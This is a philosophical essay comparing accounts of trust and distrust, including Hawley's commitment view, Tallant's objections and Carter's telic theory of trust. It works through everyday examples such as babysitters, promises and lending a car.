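In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017), Tallant argues that both of Hawley's definitions are wrong. In his example, Ethel is going on holiday and needs someone to water her plants. Alice promises to do it, and Ethel accepts. An hour later Alistair makes the same offer. He has been having personal problems, and Ethel thinks it would be good for him to get out of the house, so she tells Alice that she won't need her after all. Ethel knows that Alice promised and doesn't rely on her to keep the promise. According to Hawley's definition this is distrust, but if Alice asked "Don't you trust me?", Ethel could truthfully say that she did.

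Hawley might reply that Ethel released Alice from her promise, so there is no longer any commitment to distrust her about. But we can easily change the case of the lift home so that this reply won't work. Suppose the parent never drinks and will be driving past the party anyway. The daughter's friend still has her commitment, and the parent isn't relying on her to keep it, but the parent doesn't distrust her. The reply also doesn't answer the other half of Tallant's objection, that Ethel *does* trust Alice to water the plants, although she isn't relying on her to do so.

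On Tallant's repaired account, one distrusts someone only if one fails to rely on her *because* one has reservations about whether one can. One trusts her only if one believes that she has the commitment and either relies on her or believes that one could. This handles the cases of Ethel and the parent who doesn't drink, and it keeps Hawley's central idea.

The repair doesn't help with D'Cruz's case of a financier who buys insurance that will pay him if certain borrowers default. He believes that they are committed to repaying their loans, but he doesn't rely on them to do it because he thinks they will fail, so he has the reservations that Tallant requires. But it is odd to say that he distrusts the borrowers when he hopes they won't pay. D'Cruz suggests that distrust may be a defensive attitude towards someone who seems to be a threat. If so, distrust depends partly on what one stands to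 lose, which is not part of Hawley's definition or Tallant's.

D'Cruz also asks about a nephew who has just qualified as a lawyer and begs to represent you in a difficult case. You turn him down because he lacks experience, though you don't doubt that he would be committed to you. Whether this is distrust seems to depend on how he made the offer. If he told you he had never handled such a case, you can decline without distrusting him. But if he assured you he was ready for it, you have reason to distrust his judgement of his own abilities. Hawley's view of trustworthiness can explain this, because in the second case the nephew is offering to take on a commitment that he isn't competent to meet.

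### Tallant's later view

In *Trusting What Ought to Happen* (2022), Tallant no longer thinks that a repair is enough. In his example, Elizabeth has ordered food from a company for an important work dinner. When it is too late to arrange anything else, a friend texts her that the company is sincere but hopelessly incompetent. She now firmly believes that the food will be late, but she carries on and hopes. Tallant says that she still believes that the company has a commitment and still relies on it to meet that commitment, so on Hawley's definition she still trusts the company, although she plainly doesn't.

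Tallant reports, however, that Hawley followed Holton in holding that one can't rely on someone to do something while believing outright that she won't do it. If Elizabeth is certain that the food will be late, then she isn't relying on the company in this sense. The case works better if she only thinks the food will probably be late. She can then rely on the company without trusting it, and Hawley's definition does give the wrong answer.

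Tallant replaces commitment with what ought to happen. On his new account, A trusts B to do something if A believes that B ought to do it and would do it if called upon. Elizabeth doesn't believe the company would deliver on time, so she doesn't trust it. "Ought" has several senses. When Ethel's friend has promised to water the plants, she morally ought to water them. When we say a sturdy ladder ought to take our weight, we are making a prediction. Tallant thinks this explains why we use "trust" for both people and ladders. He denies that trusting a ladder is just relying on it, because a householder may rely on rickety windows to keep burglars out without trusting them. She may also trust a shelf to hold a vase without relying on it to do so, because she has decided to put the vase somewhere else.

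Tallant's account of distrust is less convincing. He considers a case in which Marcy has poisoned Sam and has told Jack that she will lie about it. Tallant says that Jack doesn't distrust her to tell the truth, because Jack knows she won't. On his view, distrust requires uncertainty about what the other person will do, and it brings "a creeping sense of unease". But Hawley's neighbour *never* turns off her music at midnight as promised, and it would be strange if Hawley stopped distrusting her on becoming certain of this. Marcy's case may be special because she has openly said she will lie, so nobody is waiting for her to keep her word.

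Tallant also has to deal with the strangers in the desert, who ought not to shoot each other but who, according to Hawley, shouldn't trust each other either. He answers that someone can trust even when trust is inappropriate. A traveller might believe that he and the other man ought not to shoot, put his gun away and thereby trust him, however unwisely. Tallant is right about this, but Hawley's definition also allows it if the traveller believes that there is a commitment. Hawley can then explain what is wrong with the trust, because there is no commitment and the traveller's belief is false. Tallant grants for the sake of argument that the trust would be inappropriate, but if the other man doesn't shoot, all the beliefs that make up the trust on Tallant's account are true.

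### Trust without reliance

Kelsall keeps Hawley's commitment condition on trust but drops the reliance condition. Sarah needs someone to look after her cat and thinks that her friends Tom and Anna would do it equally well. She asks Tom because he lives in her street and Anna lives in the next town. Kelsall thinks it would be wrong to say that Sarah trusts only Tom, because her reason for not asking Anna has nothing to do with Anna's character.

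Kelsall also cites Domenicucci and Holton's observation that it is natural to say, "OK, I trust you. You can look after Tibby the cat," but not, "OK, I rely on you. You can look after Tibby the cat." We use trust to explain or justify our reliance, which suggests that the trust comes first.

So Kelsall defines trust as the belief that if I relied on this person to keep a commitment, she would keep it. The definition also specifies the relationship in which I would be relying on her, since we may want goodwill from a friend but only a commitment to public service from a politician. Hawley used "trust" to mean relying on someone to keep a commitment that one believes she has, which Kelsall calls "trusting reliance". On Kelsall's definition, one can trust someone without relying on her commitments. For example, a regulator that has to treat three organisations alike may impose tight rules on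 all of them because one is untrustworthy. It can still trust the other two, although it relies on the rules.

Someone can also meet Hawley's definition of trust without trusting. Sam's wife Susan has had an affair, and they have decided to stay together. Sam makes himself stop checking up on her but still has serious doubts about her. On Hawley's definition he already trusts her, since he believes that she is committed to being faithful and relies on her to be. Kelsall says that Sam is only treating her as if he trusted her, and that he will come to trust her if his doubts fade. Kelsall supports this with psychological studies in which people whose partners had been unfaithful took their own urge to monitor their partners as a sign of how little they trusted them.

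One objection is that a mere belief can't be betrayed. Kelsall agrees, and says that people betray our trusting reliance on them. Trust makes us willing to rely on others in this way, and so indirectly exposes us to betrayal. This fits Sam's case well, because if Susan had another affair, he would have grounds to feel betrayed even though he had never really stopped doubting her.

Kelsall's definition may be too broad, however. Hawley's colleagues have never said that they would buy her champagne, but they may be conscientious people who would buy it if they committed themselves and she relied on them. By Kelsall's definition she therefore trusts them to buy her champagne, which is one of the things Hawley set out to deny. It would be more natural to say that she *would* trust them to do it if they had promised. The same may be true of Sarah, who might well say of Anna, "I'd trust her with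 the cat." Tallant's 2017 repair avoids the problem by requiring the truster to believe that the commitment already exists, but then Sarah doesn't trust Anna unless Anna has offered to help.

### Whether commitment explains enough

If people can have commitments by default, without wanting them and without anyone mentioning them, we might suspect that "commitment" is just a name for whatever we can properly trust people to do. Hawley's account would then be true but uninformative. In many of her cases, though, we can identify the commitment without asking whether anybody trusts the person, for example by finding out whether a colleague promised lunch or what a signalman's job requires. This is harder to do for the best friend who never said that she would help. Our main reason for thinking that she has a commitment may be that it would make sense to feel betrayed if she stayed away. If so,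 we can't also use the commitment to explain why feeling betrayed would make sense.

The breadth of the notion also causes trouble in particular cases. In *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, Tallant describes a detective who learns that Smith has agreed to rob a shop for a gangster who is blackmailing him. She relies on Smith to do it so that she can catch the gangster. If Smith refuses at the last minute, her plan fails, but he hasn't betrayed her. Hawley could say that an agreement made under blackmail isn't a genuine commitment, but this wouldn't help if Smith were a willing robber. Nor can she simply say that Smith's commitment was to somebody else, because so was the promise made by the daughter's friend. Perhaps the difference is that the friend promised something for the daughter's sake, and the daughter's parents share that concern. That would bring back some of what Baier meant by taking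 care of what the truster values.

Tallant's other case is less troubling for Hawley. Ash, a runner with almost no chance, says in an interview that he is there to win, and a nearly bankrupt gambler bets everything on him. Tallant says Ash has a sincere commitment to winning, and the gambler relies on him without trusting him. Tallant thinks the only reason to interpret Ash's words differently would be to save Hawley's theory. But nobody who heard the interview would accuse Ash of breaking his word if he came last, and that is a better reason. Ash is committed to winning in the sense of being determined to win, which isn't what Hawley meant by commitment.

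Infants pose a different problem, since a baby can't believe that its mother has a commitment. Tallant replies that Hawley was defining what it is to trust someone *to do something*, and that a baby can trust its parents without trusting them to feed it later. This protects the definition by leaving out the trust that Baier thought came first. Hawley's account of trustworthiness handles infants better, because parents have commitments to their children as parents, and a mother who neglects her baby is untrustworthy whether or not the baby knows what she owes it.

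Baier and Hawley would also take different approaches to someone who keeps the letter of a commitment but neglects its purpose. Suppose a man promises to water his neighbour's tomatoes every evening while she is away. It rains heavily all week, and he goes on watering them until the roots rot. For Baier, the neighbour let him take care of her tomatoes, with some discretion about how, and he didn't take care of them. Hawley advised honouring the spirit of one's commitments, so she can say that he had implicitly committed himself to keeping the tomatoes alive and failed. They agree that he let his neighbour down, but to find the spirit of his promise, Hawley has to ask what the watering was for, and it was for the care of the tomatoes, which is where Baier began.

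Hawley and Baier differ more if the man told his neighbour at the start that he would turn on the hose at seven, that he knew nothing about plants and that she shouldn't expect anything else of him. Hawley can then say that he kept his commitment, and that the neighbour was wrong if she trusted him to do more. Baier would first have to decide whether she had left him in charge of her tomatoes or only of the hose.

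## What kind of expectation trust is

Baier, Jones and Hawley disagree about what a truster counts on, but each supposes that she expects the trustee to do what she trusts him to do. Her expectation could be a prediction that he will do it, a demand that he do it, or both. Once we know which it is, we can ask whether she must believe that he will do it or can trust him while still in doubt.

### The participant stance

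In 1994 Richard Holton defined trusting someone to do something as relying on her to do it while being ready to feel betrayed if she doesn't and grateful if she does. He drew on P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which introduced the term "reactive attitudes" for feelings such as resentment and gratitude, which we have towards people but not towards objects, and which go with holding someone responsible. You probably resent a man who treads on your foot to reach a bus seat before you, because of what it shows about his attitude to you, but you don't resent one who treads on it because the driver braked, even though that hurts too. Holton calls the outlook from which such feelings make sense the participant stance. We give it up when we treat someone purely as a thing to predict or manage, as a nurse may have to do with a delirious patient.

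Holton's example is a rock climber who can take either the rope or her partner's hand, and thinks them equally reliable. She has a reason to take the hand that she doesn't have for taking the rope, because in taking it she trusts her partner, and their relationship moves forward a little. Since she is equally confident in both, whatever trust adds to reliance can't be extra confidence.

A readiness to feel betrayed is close to a demand, but it is unclear what the truster can demand, and why. *Demoralising Trust* compares two cases. If a stranger steals your laptop, you can properly resent it, but feeling betrayed would be misplaced. If he had first promised to watch the laptop while you took a phone call, you would be right to feel betrayed. You regard him as a responsible person in both cases, so the participant stance can't explain the difference, but the promise can. In later work with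 Domenicucci, Holton put less weight on betrayal.

Gratitude raises a different difficulty for the view that trust is only a demand. We aren't usually very grateful to people for giving us what they owe us, so on this view trusters should take it for granted when others do what they were trusted to do. But the stamp owner will sincerely thank her neighbour when she gets home. She seems to have expected something partly owed and partly kind.

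### Two kinds of trust in Faulkner

Faulkner combines the demand with a forecast. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes *predictive trust*, in which someone relies on another person and believes that he will do what she is relying on him to do, from *affective trust*. If predictive trust goes wrong, the truster has made a bad forecast, and she can be disappointed but not betrayed. Affective trust also involves reliance, but it adds a normative expectation with two parts:

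1. The trustee ought to prove dependable.
2. He will prove dependable for that reason.

The second condition is a prediction about how the trustee will respond to the first. A landlord who thinks his tenant ought to pay the rent but never will doesn't trust him. Baier's shoppers think the poisoner ought to leave the food alone and that he will, but they expect him to do so out of fear, so they don't trust him affectively either.

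Faulkner uses affective trust to explain why we believe strangers. Suppose a traveller asks a passer-by the way to the station. She wants the truth, but in Faulkner's example he wants only to influence her by getting her to believe him. If she trusts him, she believes he can see that she depends on him. She presumes that he will therefore recognise that she expects the truth and, other things being equal, will tell it for that reason. This presumption makes it reasonable for her to take his word even though she knows nothing about him. Her trust also gives him a reason to be truthful, which makes him more likely to tell the truth if he has internalised the norms of trust.

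Peter Graham objected that this last condition removes the problem instead of solving it. If passers-by have internalised such norms, they were never interested only in getting people to believe them. The traveller could then rely on an ordinary prediction that most people are honest about directions. This seems right as a criticism of Faulkner's puzzle, but it doesn't affect his definition. If she trusts the passer-by affectively, she is still predicting how he will respond to a demand.

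### A friendship that fades

On Faulkner's account, a trustee who lets an affective truster down has usually failed to do something he ought to have done. Bennett argues in *Demoralising Trust* that trust can fail when nobody has done anything wrong. Bennett is arguing mainly against the early Jones, McLeod, Cogley and others who think that trusters count on people's moral qualities or obligations, but the argument also bears on Faulkner's first condition.

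Andrea and Ben have been close friends since childhood. When Andrea returns from a year abroad, Ben no longer finds her jokes funny, he has lost interest in the hobbies they shared, and he has new friends. He gradually stops accepting her invitations, and the friendship ends. Andrea had trusted him to make time for her and to care about what happened to her, and he has disappointed that trust. But he may have tried hard to save the friendship, and he may have explained his change of heart kindly. Pretending to like her would have been dishonest and patronising. Bennett calls this "innocent disappointment". It can hurt as much as betrayal, and Andrea has no legitimate complaint against Ben to console her.

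Bennett argues that Andrea had trusted Ben long before there was any sign of trouble, in reply to the objections that she only hoped he would stay her friend or that by the end it was a mistake to trust him. Her trust was about the future, and people don't put a time limit on trusting a friend. Later events can disappoint that trust without showing that it was a mistake at the time.

A better reply separates two things Andrea expected. Bennett grants, for the sake of argument, that friends owe each other time and care while they are friends, and says only that Ben doesn't owe Andrea his friendship. On that assumption, her expectation that he would come to her aid was a demand as well as a forecast, and he met it for as long as it applied. Her expectation that he would go on liking her was a very important forecast, but she had no right to demand it. It was predictive trust, in Faulkner's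 terms, so she can't complain of betrayal. If Ben now told his new friends her secrets, she could complain, even though the friendship is over.

Bennett could say that this makes Andrea's confidence in Ben too much like confidence in a car. She expected him to act from what he valued, rather than predicting his behaviour from his habits. Bennett defines trust as confidence that someone will act from a commitment we think she has. Unlike Hawley's commitments, these include whatever a person cares about, even if she hasn't bound herself to it. Bennett also points out that Ben could have kept coming to dinner because he knew Andrea depended on his company. He would then have done everything she could demand of him, but she would still have been disappointed.

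That last point is hard to answer, and it shows that friends count on more than they can demand. But Bennett's definition oddly implies that a neighbour trusts Kant if she relies on his regularity because she thinks he values routine and acts on that value. Bennett accepts this, but adds that trusters must share the commitment they are counting on, in order to exclude confidence tricksters. Neighbours who loved routine as much as Kant did would still qualify, yet they would have no more right to complain than anyone else if he slept in. So we seem to need the demand to separate trust from reliance in ordinary cases, even if intimate trust goes beyond it.

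### Falling backwards

The second dispute is about whether trusting someone to do something includes believing that he will do it. Holton thought it didn't, because of an exercise from drama classes. A student with her eyes shut, dizzy from turning round, falls backwards for a ring of people to catch her. Just before she falls, she weighs up whether to do it, and Holton said that this feels like deciding whether to trust. She may decide to trust them even when she is very unsure that they will catch her, but she can't decide to *believe* that they will, so trusting them can't require that belief.

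Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, replies that two different things could be happening. The student may ask herself whether she trusts these people and find that she does, because she believes they will catch her. Any fear she still has is like a fear of the dark, and she can remind herself that students play this game all the time and always catch each other. Or she may find that she can't tell whether they will catch her. Then her fear is reasonable, and she has to think of something that makes falling worth the risk, such as the good it will do the class. Hieronymi calls the first case "full-fledged trust" and the second "entrusting", a word Baier had used whether or not the truster had doubts.

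She thinks entrusting falls short of trust, and gives an example. Two people agree in the morning to meet for dinner and plan an event. Later one of them hears that the other's friends are all going to his favourite restaurant that night to celebrate a promotion. She no longer knows whether he will come, but she decides to go, and when he arrives she tells him about her doubts and how she overcame them. He is likely to be more bothered that she doubted him than impressed that she decided to "trust" him. If he had often stood her up, we would be more willing to say that she had decided to trust him, but only because nobody could reasonably have expected more of her.

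Some reasons for trusting a man with a secret are about him, for example that he is discreet and cares what happens to us. Others are about trust itself, for example that friends should trust one another, or that telling him would bring us closer. Hieronymi's main claim is that the more we need reasons of the second sort to get ourselves to trust him, the less we trust him.

Her argument depends on what it is to believe something for a reason. We come to believe that he will keep the secret by settling whether he will. The benefit of trust to friendships is a reason to think that trusting him would be good, but it doesn't help to settle whether he will keep the secret. Someone convinced by this reason may end up wanting to trust him, or may tell him the secret to build trust, but neither amounts to trusting him.

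Hieronymi accepts that people also use "trust" in a looser sense. If I tell a dangerous secret to someone I have little confidence in, I have trusted him a great deal in the looser sense, because I have risked a great betrayal, but very little in the stricter sense that she defends. She supports the stricter sense by imagining two people who each tell a friend a secret, one with complete confidence and the other with doubts. Both friends repeat it, in the same circumstances and for the same reasons. The confident person loses her faith in her friend as well as her secret, while the doubter can tell herself that she knew it was a gamble. Hieronymi concludes that the confident person suffers the greater betrayal, because she trusted her friend more.

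Hieronymi claims that more trust means more betrayal when everything else is equal. That isn't obvious, since the person who trusted more may only have been more surprised. Hieronymi allows that there can be betrayal without trust, and Hawley gave the example of Judas. Jesus knew what Judas would do, so he couldn't have trusted him not to do it, but Judas still betrayed him. Kirton (2018), in *Matters of Interpersonal Trust*, thinks that people's power to betray us varies instead with our need to be attached to them. This would explain why an unfaithful husband can betray a wife who stopped trusting him years ago.

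Kirton also distinguishes trust as an activity, which is relying on someone, from trust as a state of mind, which is being assured about her. This would make Holton and Hieronymi both partly right, because the student in the ring can decide to rely on someone but not to feel assured about her. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises the puzzle that we rely on people for practical reasons but don't trust them for practical reasons, which makes it hard to see how trust could be a kind of reliance. This puzzle may come from the same ambiguity.

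### Trusting against the evidence

Sometimes trusting someone requires believing her. Suppose a friend whose colleagues accuse her of an important mistake says that she didn't make it, and asks us to trust her. As Hieronymi points out, she wants us to believe her, not merely to give her the benefit of the doubt by acting as though she were innocent. Holton thought that we could decide to trust her to tell the truth, and that we would come to believe her as a result. Hieronymi objects that such a belief would be unstable. If we were rational, we would lose it once we recognized that we had acquired it because we wanted to be good friends, which has nothing to do with whether she made the mistake.

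Judith Baker had used a similar example in 1987 to argue against the belief account. There is evidence that a friend is guilty, but someone who trusts her goes on believing she is innocent, and may have to ignore the evidence to do so. Believing something doesn't normally require ignoring evidence. Faulkner argued in 2007 that trust can show "a wilful insensitivity to the evidence". If a woman needs evidence before she believes that her brother will repay her, Faulkner thinks she doesn't really trust him.

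Baker's case is a strange objection to the belief account, because the person who trusts her friend does believe her friend is innocent. The case is a problem only if that belief has to respond to evidence as a belief about tomorrow's weather does, which Hieronymi denies. If we treated our friend's word like the reading on a good thermometer, we wouldn't be trusting her, however accurate we thought she was. We trust her when we think about her reasons for telling us the truth, including the fact that we are relying on her, and take it for granted that she will act on them. People treat themselves in much the same way. Someone who intends to go to a lecture at noon thinks about her reasons for going, rather than studying her past behaviour to work out whether she will be there. She needs no proof that she is reasonable, as long as nothing suggests otherwise.

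If this is right, trust may be a default that needs no evidence until something undermines it, and we should expect it to respond slowly to evidence. Hieronymi offers the idea only as a sketch. Arnon Keren, who also defends a belief account, suggests that trusters have reasons to set aside some of their other reasons, which would explain why a friend doesn't weigh up every rumour. Neither suggestion would excuse someone who still believed in her friend's innocence after a full confession, but it isn't clear that she should count as a model of trust.

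Philosophers who deny that trust is a belief also face a difficult case, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. You lend £100 to someone you love who has a terrible record of repaying debts. He lost your trust years ago, but you still wish that he would pay this time. If trust is a belief, it is easy to say what is missing, since you don't believe that he will repay you. The missing element is harder to identify if trust is some other positive attitude. Jones can appeal to the difference between hope and optimism, but she has to explain how a lender could be optimistic about getting the money back, in a sense strong enough for trust, without believing that he will get it back. Helen, who trusted the treasurer of the gardening club, surely believed that he hadn't taken the £300.

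Hieronymi also argues that we can't trust someone simply because trusting them seems worthwhile. People can pretend to trust someone, but they can't trust insincerely, because whether we trust people shows what we think of them. On her view, parents who lend a teenager the car to make him more responsible have not fully trusted him, whatever they tell him.

### Where Baier, Jones, Hawley and Carter stand

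Carter defines trust by what would make it succeed, so he can leave more open than the others do.

| | Forecast or demand? | Does trusting require belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Baier | Confidence in the other's good will; the truster need not think about what anyone owes her | Yes, usually an implicit belief in good will and competence, along with feeling and will |
| Jones (1996) | A forecast about motive: the thought of someone counting on her will move the trustee | Not a belief that she will come through; optimism takes its place |
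| Hawley | A demand: the trustee has a commitment to meet | Yes, but the belief is that the commitment exists |
| Carter | Neither is essential; trust succeeds if the trustee takes care of things as entrusted | He takes no side |

Baier's position is hard to place because she wanted her account to cover infants, who can't demand anything in the relevant sense, but also said that trusters can be let down and not merely disappointed. Philosophers usually count Hawley as a belief theorist, but she and Hieronymi require different beliefs. The woman who went to dinner full of doubts believed that her companion had a commitment and relied on him to meet it, so by Hawley's definition she trusted him.

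### What makes trust reasonable

Suppose Claire's brother Joe used to gamble. He has quit twice before and relapsed both times, but he has now gone a year without a bet. Their mother owes a builder £2,000 in cash, and Joe offers to take it to him. Claire thinks the money is only slightly more likely than not to arrive. She also knows that nobody in the family has let Joe handle money for years, and that letting him do it now might help the two of them more than another long talk.

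On a belief account like Hieronymi's, only facts that bear on whether Joe will deliver the money can make it reasonable to trust him to do so. These include his year without a bet and his character, but not the good that trusting him would do for his relationship with Claire, which may still be an excellent reason to give him the envelope. If Claire made herself feel sure of Joe because she wanted her brother back, her trust would be unreasonable in the way wishful thinking is.

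Karen Frost-Arnold's account (2014) allows Claire's relationship with Joe to count as a reason to trust him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frost-Arnold treats trust as a kind of acceptance, and to accept a claim is to use it as a premise in one's plans, whether or not one believes it. Claire could accept that Joe will deliver the money by telling the builder to expect him at five and making no other arrangements. We can accept things for practical reasons, so her hope of repairing things with Joe could help make her trust reasonable, even though it is no evidence that he will go straight to the builder.

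Someone could hold either view and still advise Claire to give Joe the money. The views differ on what she could say if Joe asked whether she trusted him to deliver it. She could say yes on Frost-Arnold's account, but on Hieronymi's that would be an exaggeration. She could say only that she is trusting him *with* the money, and Joe would probably notice the difference.

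## Carter: trust as an attempt that can succeed or fail

Hieronymi and Frost-Arnold disagree about what state of mind Claire must be in to count as trusting Joe with the £2,000. In *A Telic Theory of Trust* (2024), J. Adam Carter, an epistemologist at the University of Glasgow, starts instead by asking what it is to trust someone well. He thinks the answer depends on what people are trying to bring about when they trust. "Telic" comes from the Greek word for a goal.

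Carter defines trusting as an attempt in which the truster relies on a trustee and, by doing so, aims to have the trustee take care of things as entrusted. Claire's attempt succeeds if Joe takes the money to the builder and fails if he takes it to a betting shop or leaves it on the bus. Whether she believes he will go to the builder, or feels optimistic about it, is a separate matter.

Carter borrows Baier's language of entrusting without committing himself to her view of motives. In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, he explains that he means the words "as entrusted" to be neutral, so that others can fill them in. Someone who agrees with Baier can add that Joe must act out of goodwill, and someone who agrees with Hawley can add that Joe must believe he is committed to delivering the money. Carter can therefore set standards for trusting before the dispute about motives is settled, although the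 dispute matters again when he has to say exactly what counts as success.

### Archers and childminders

Carter takes his standards from Ernest Sosa, who treats a belief as an attempt to reach the truth and assesses it as one might assess an archer's shot. We can ask whether the arrow hit the target, whether the archer shot skilfully, and whether the arrow hit *because* she shot skilfully. A shot can pass the first two tests and fail the third. Suppose a gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second blows it back. The archer shot skilfully, but the arrow hit the target because of the second gust. Sosa calls a shot apt if it hits because of the archer's skill. He thinks knowledge is belief that is apt in the same way, which explains why someone who guesses the right answer doesn't know it.

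Carter, in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, asks the same questions about trust. The father in Jones's example chose a childminder at random from the phone book and happened to find an excellent one. His daughter had a good evening and was in bed by eight, as he had asked, so his trust succeeded. But he trusted incompetently, because people who choose childminders that way often get bad ones.

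Now suppose the father first rings three families who have used the same babysitter for years and asks how she copes when something goes wrong. They all praise her. But at nine her boyfriend rings, and she leaves the girl alone to go and meet him, which none of the families could have predicted. The father's trust fails, but he trusted competently and has little to blame himself for.

In a third version, the childminder's boyfriend rings and she tosses a coin to decide whether to go. It lands heads, so she stays. The father chose carefully, but that isn't why his daughter was safe. Carter's own case has the same structure. Inspector Pazzi is trying to catch an art thief and relies on a museum curator who has always been trustworthy. The thief turns out to be the curator's lover, and the curator tosses a coin before deciding not to betray Pazzi. Trust is apt only if it succeeds because of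 the truster's competence. The father's trust would have been apt if the childminder had refused to go because she was as conscientious as the three families had said.

Carter defines a competence as a disposition to succeed often enough, where how often is enough depends on the activity. A good baseball hitter succeeds about three times in ten, but someone who falls off her bicycle half the time can't ride one. The disposition only has to hold in normal conditions. A woman isn't a bad driver just because she would crash if she were drunk or the road were icy. Carter likewise doesn't count it against a truster if she would choose badly on drugs, or in a city that happened to be full of liars. Nor does it count against the father if a fraudster gets him to hire her by showing him forged certificates that nobody could have recognised as fake. Carter also sets aside situations where the trustee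 would gain enormously from betrayal, or where the task calls for abnormal effort or skill.

People can lack this competence by thinking too well or too badly of others, overlooking how much they themselves have to lose, or failing to see what the other person would gain by cheating. But a competent truster needn't be able to explain her choices. Carter agrees with Hardin that good reasons for trusting help, but he thinks that whatever makes someone reliable at trusting may work without her being aware of it. So a father with an excellent instinct for childminders could trust one aptly even if all he could say was that he liked her. However, his instinct may feel to him just like another father's prejudice in favour of anyone with a certain accent.

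### Knowing when to hold back

Carter gives the example of Mr X, who has read *The Art of the Deal* and several self-help books and overestimates his influence over people. He tells Mrs Y something in confidence. She has little to gain by repeating it and keeps it to herself. Mr X is a good enough judge of people in ordinary cases like this one, so his trust is apt. But he would just as readily have told her something she could have sold for a fortune, and he isn't reliable in that kind of case. Carter compares him with a basketball player who scores from within his range but has no idea where it ends.

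A better truster also judges whether her trust is likely to be apt on this occasion, and lets that judgement guide her. Carter calls the result convictive, or "convictively apt", trust. He imagines Sherlock Holmes correctly judging that he can trust Mrs Hudson with an important task and then, out of boredom, tossing a coin to decide whether to do it. Holmes's trust and his assessment of the risk are both apt, but his trust is not convictively apt because the assessment did not guide it.

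In the book, Carter connects each of these levels with a different aim. Someone who trusts without thinking about it, as most of us trust the people we live with, aims only for the trustee to take care of things. Someone who trusts after deliberation has the more demanding aim of trusting if, and only if, her trust would be apt.

A truster can't check everything, and Carter doesn't think she has to. Suppose a man lends money to someone who will repay him online. The world's banking systems might have crashed that morning, or hackers might have stolen the lender's identity, and in either case repaying him would have taken extraordinary skill or effort. Carter says the lender isn't negligent in taking it for granted that none of this has happened, even if, unknown to him, it very nearly did. Similarly, an athlete needn't worry about earthquakes. Under a rule from Carter's later treatment of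 risk, a truster may ignore a risk if following the rules that keep cooperation going would do nothing to reduce it. A patient can ignore the chance that a freak computer fault will change her prescription, because she could guard against it only by redoing her doctor's work herself.

Distrust fits into the same scheme. Carter (2022), in *Trust as performance*, describes it as holding back from trusting for the sake of an aim. A hunter who lets a difficult shot go is still trying to hunt well, but someone who has never picked up a bow isn't holding back from anything. Hawley wasn't holding back from trusting her neighbour to write her chapter either, since she wasn't looking for anybody to write it. Carter can also explain why Ethel didn't distrust Alice when she turned her down for Alistair's sake. Ethel held back, but not to avoid a disappointment.

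Unreflective distrust aims at avoiding trust that would fail, and deliberate distrust at avoiding trust that wouldn't be apt. Distrust can meet one of these standards and fail the other. Suppose the father sees the excellent childminder's number in the phone book, reflects that he knows nothing about her, and doesn't ring. He made a mistake by the first standard, since she would have looked after his daughter well, but he did the right thing by the second, because only luck would have made it go well. This seems a sensible verdict on the father, but it is odd to call what he did distrust, and the childminder would have no reason to be hurt by it. The wrong that Hawley saw in groundless distrust is easier to understand if distrusting someone involves a low opinion of her, and a person can hold back from trusting a stranger without having any opinion of her.

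### Insuring the car and following it

Carter finds a puzzle in Baier's remark that trust may not survive an inspection of its roots. Checking on people seems the obvious way to get better at trusting them, but it also seems to end our trust in them. He takes an example from Jeremy Wanderer and Leo Townsend, in which a parent spends an evening out watching the babysitter through a "nanny-cam". She has more evidence about her babysitter than other parents have about theirs, but we would hardly say she trusts the babysitter more.

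Carter answers that a reflective truster mainly monitors herself. The father can ask whether he judges childminders well, or whether he is too tired to judge anyone today, without filming the one he has hired. Carter claims only to avoid the puzzle, not to solve it. Part of the difficulty remains, because conditions are normal only if the trustee doesn't stand to gain too much by cheating, and the father can't find that out by examining himself. He has to check it before the evening starts and not check again during it.

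Some precautions don't involve checking on the person you trust. In an example from *Therapeutic trust* (Carter 2022), you lend your car to a teenager for the weekend and buy extra insurance in case he damages it. You still trust him with the car, and he can still betray you. Hiring people to go with him or following the car yourself would be different, because that makes him less likely to let you down, whereas the insurance only limits the damage if he does. Arnon Keren wrote that someone who takes *every* precaution against another person's failure is relying on her and not trusting her, and Carter does not dispute this. Some of Keren's other remarks seem to rule out precautions altogether, but Carter thinks this is plausible only when we trust someone to tell us the truth, because taking precautions then means looking for other evidence instead of taking the speaker's word.

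The distinction between limiting harm and preventing failure needs refining, because some precautions make failure less likely without reducing trust. Parents who pump up the tyres before handing over the keys make an accident less likely, but nobody would say that they trust their son any less. Following him in another car is different because it takes away much of his freedom to drive well or badly, and Baier thought that trusting someone involves giving them such freedom. Carter's book comes closer to capturing this difference. He argues there that trusters remain vulnerable to two sorts of risk: those so remote that no cooperative precaution would help, and those that could be reduced only by weakening the cooperation itself. The risk that the son will speed is of the second sort, since parents who prevent it by driving behind him all weekend haven't really put him in charge of the car.

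Carter's Glasgow colleague Emma Gordon doubts that monitoring is always bad for trust. In *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust*, Gordon (2022) distinguishes two claims that philosophers tend to conflate. The first is that we aren't trusting someone in a matter while we are monitoring her in it. The second is that monitoring erodes trust. Gordon argues mainly against the second. Suppose you ask a reliable relative to do a job and then, by coincidence, can't avoid watching him do it. If you watch without suspicion, watching him doesn't weaken your trust.

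Gordon offers a case against the possible reply that only monitoring meant to reduce risk does any harm. Alice and her partner had trusted each other for ten years until she received a message he had meant for someone else and discovered his affair. She agrees to give the relationship another chance. Her partner can promise that the affair is over, but his promises are now nearly worthless, so at first she needs other evidence. Gordon cites family therapists who regard proof that the affair has stopped as part of rebuilding trust, and Alice may have to get that proof by checking up on him.

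This is a good reason to reject the claim that monitoring always erodes trust, but it does little to weaken the other claim. On the evenings when Alice reads her partner's messages, it would be strange to say that she trusts him not to be having an affair. We would more naturally say that reading them has helped her reach the point where she can stop.

### Lending the car to build trust

Therapeutic trust is hard to explain for theorists who define trust by an attitude. Parents who lend a teenager the car to make him more responsible are usually less confident than someone who lends it to a reliable friend. These theorists can say that the parents don't trust him, or they can loosen the definition to include such cases. Carter discusses three attempts to solve this problem before giving his own.

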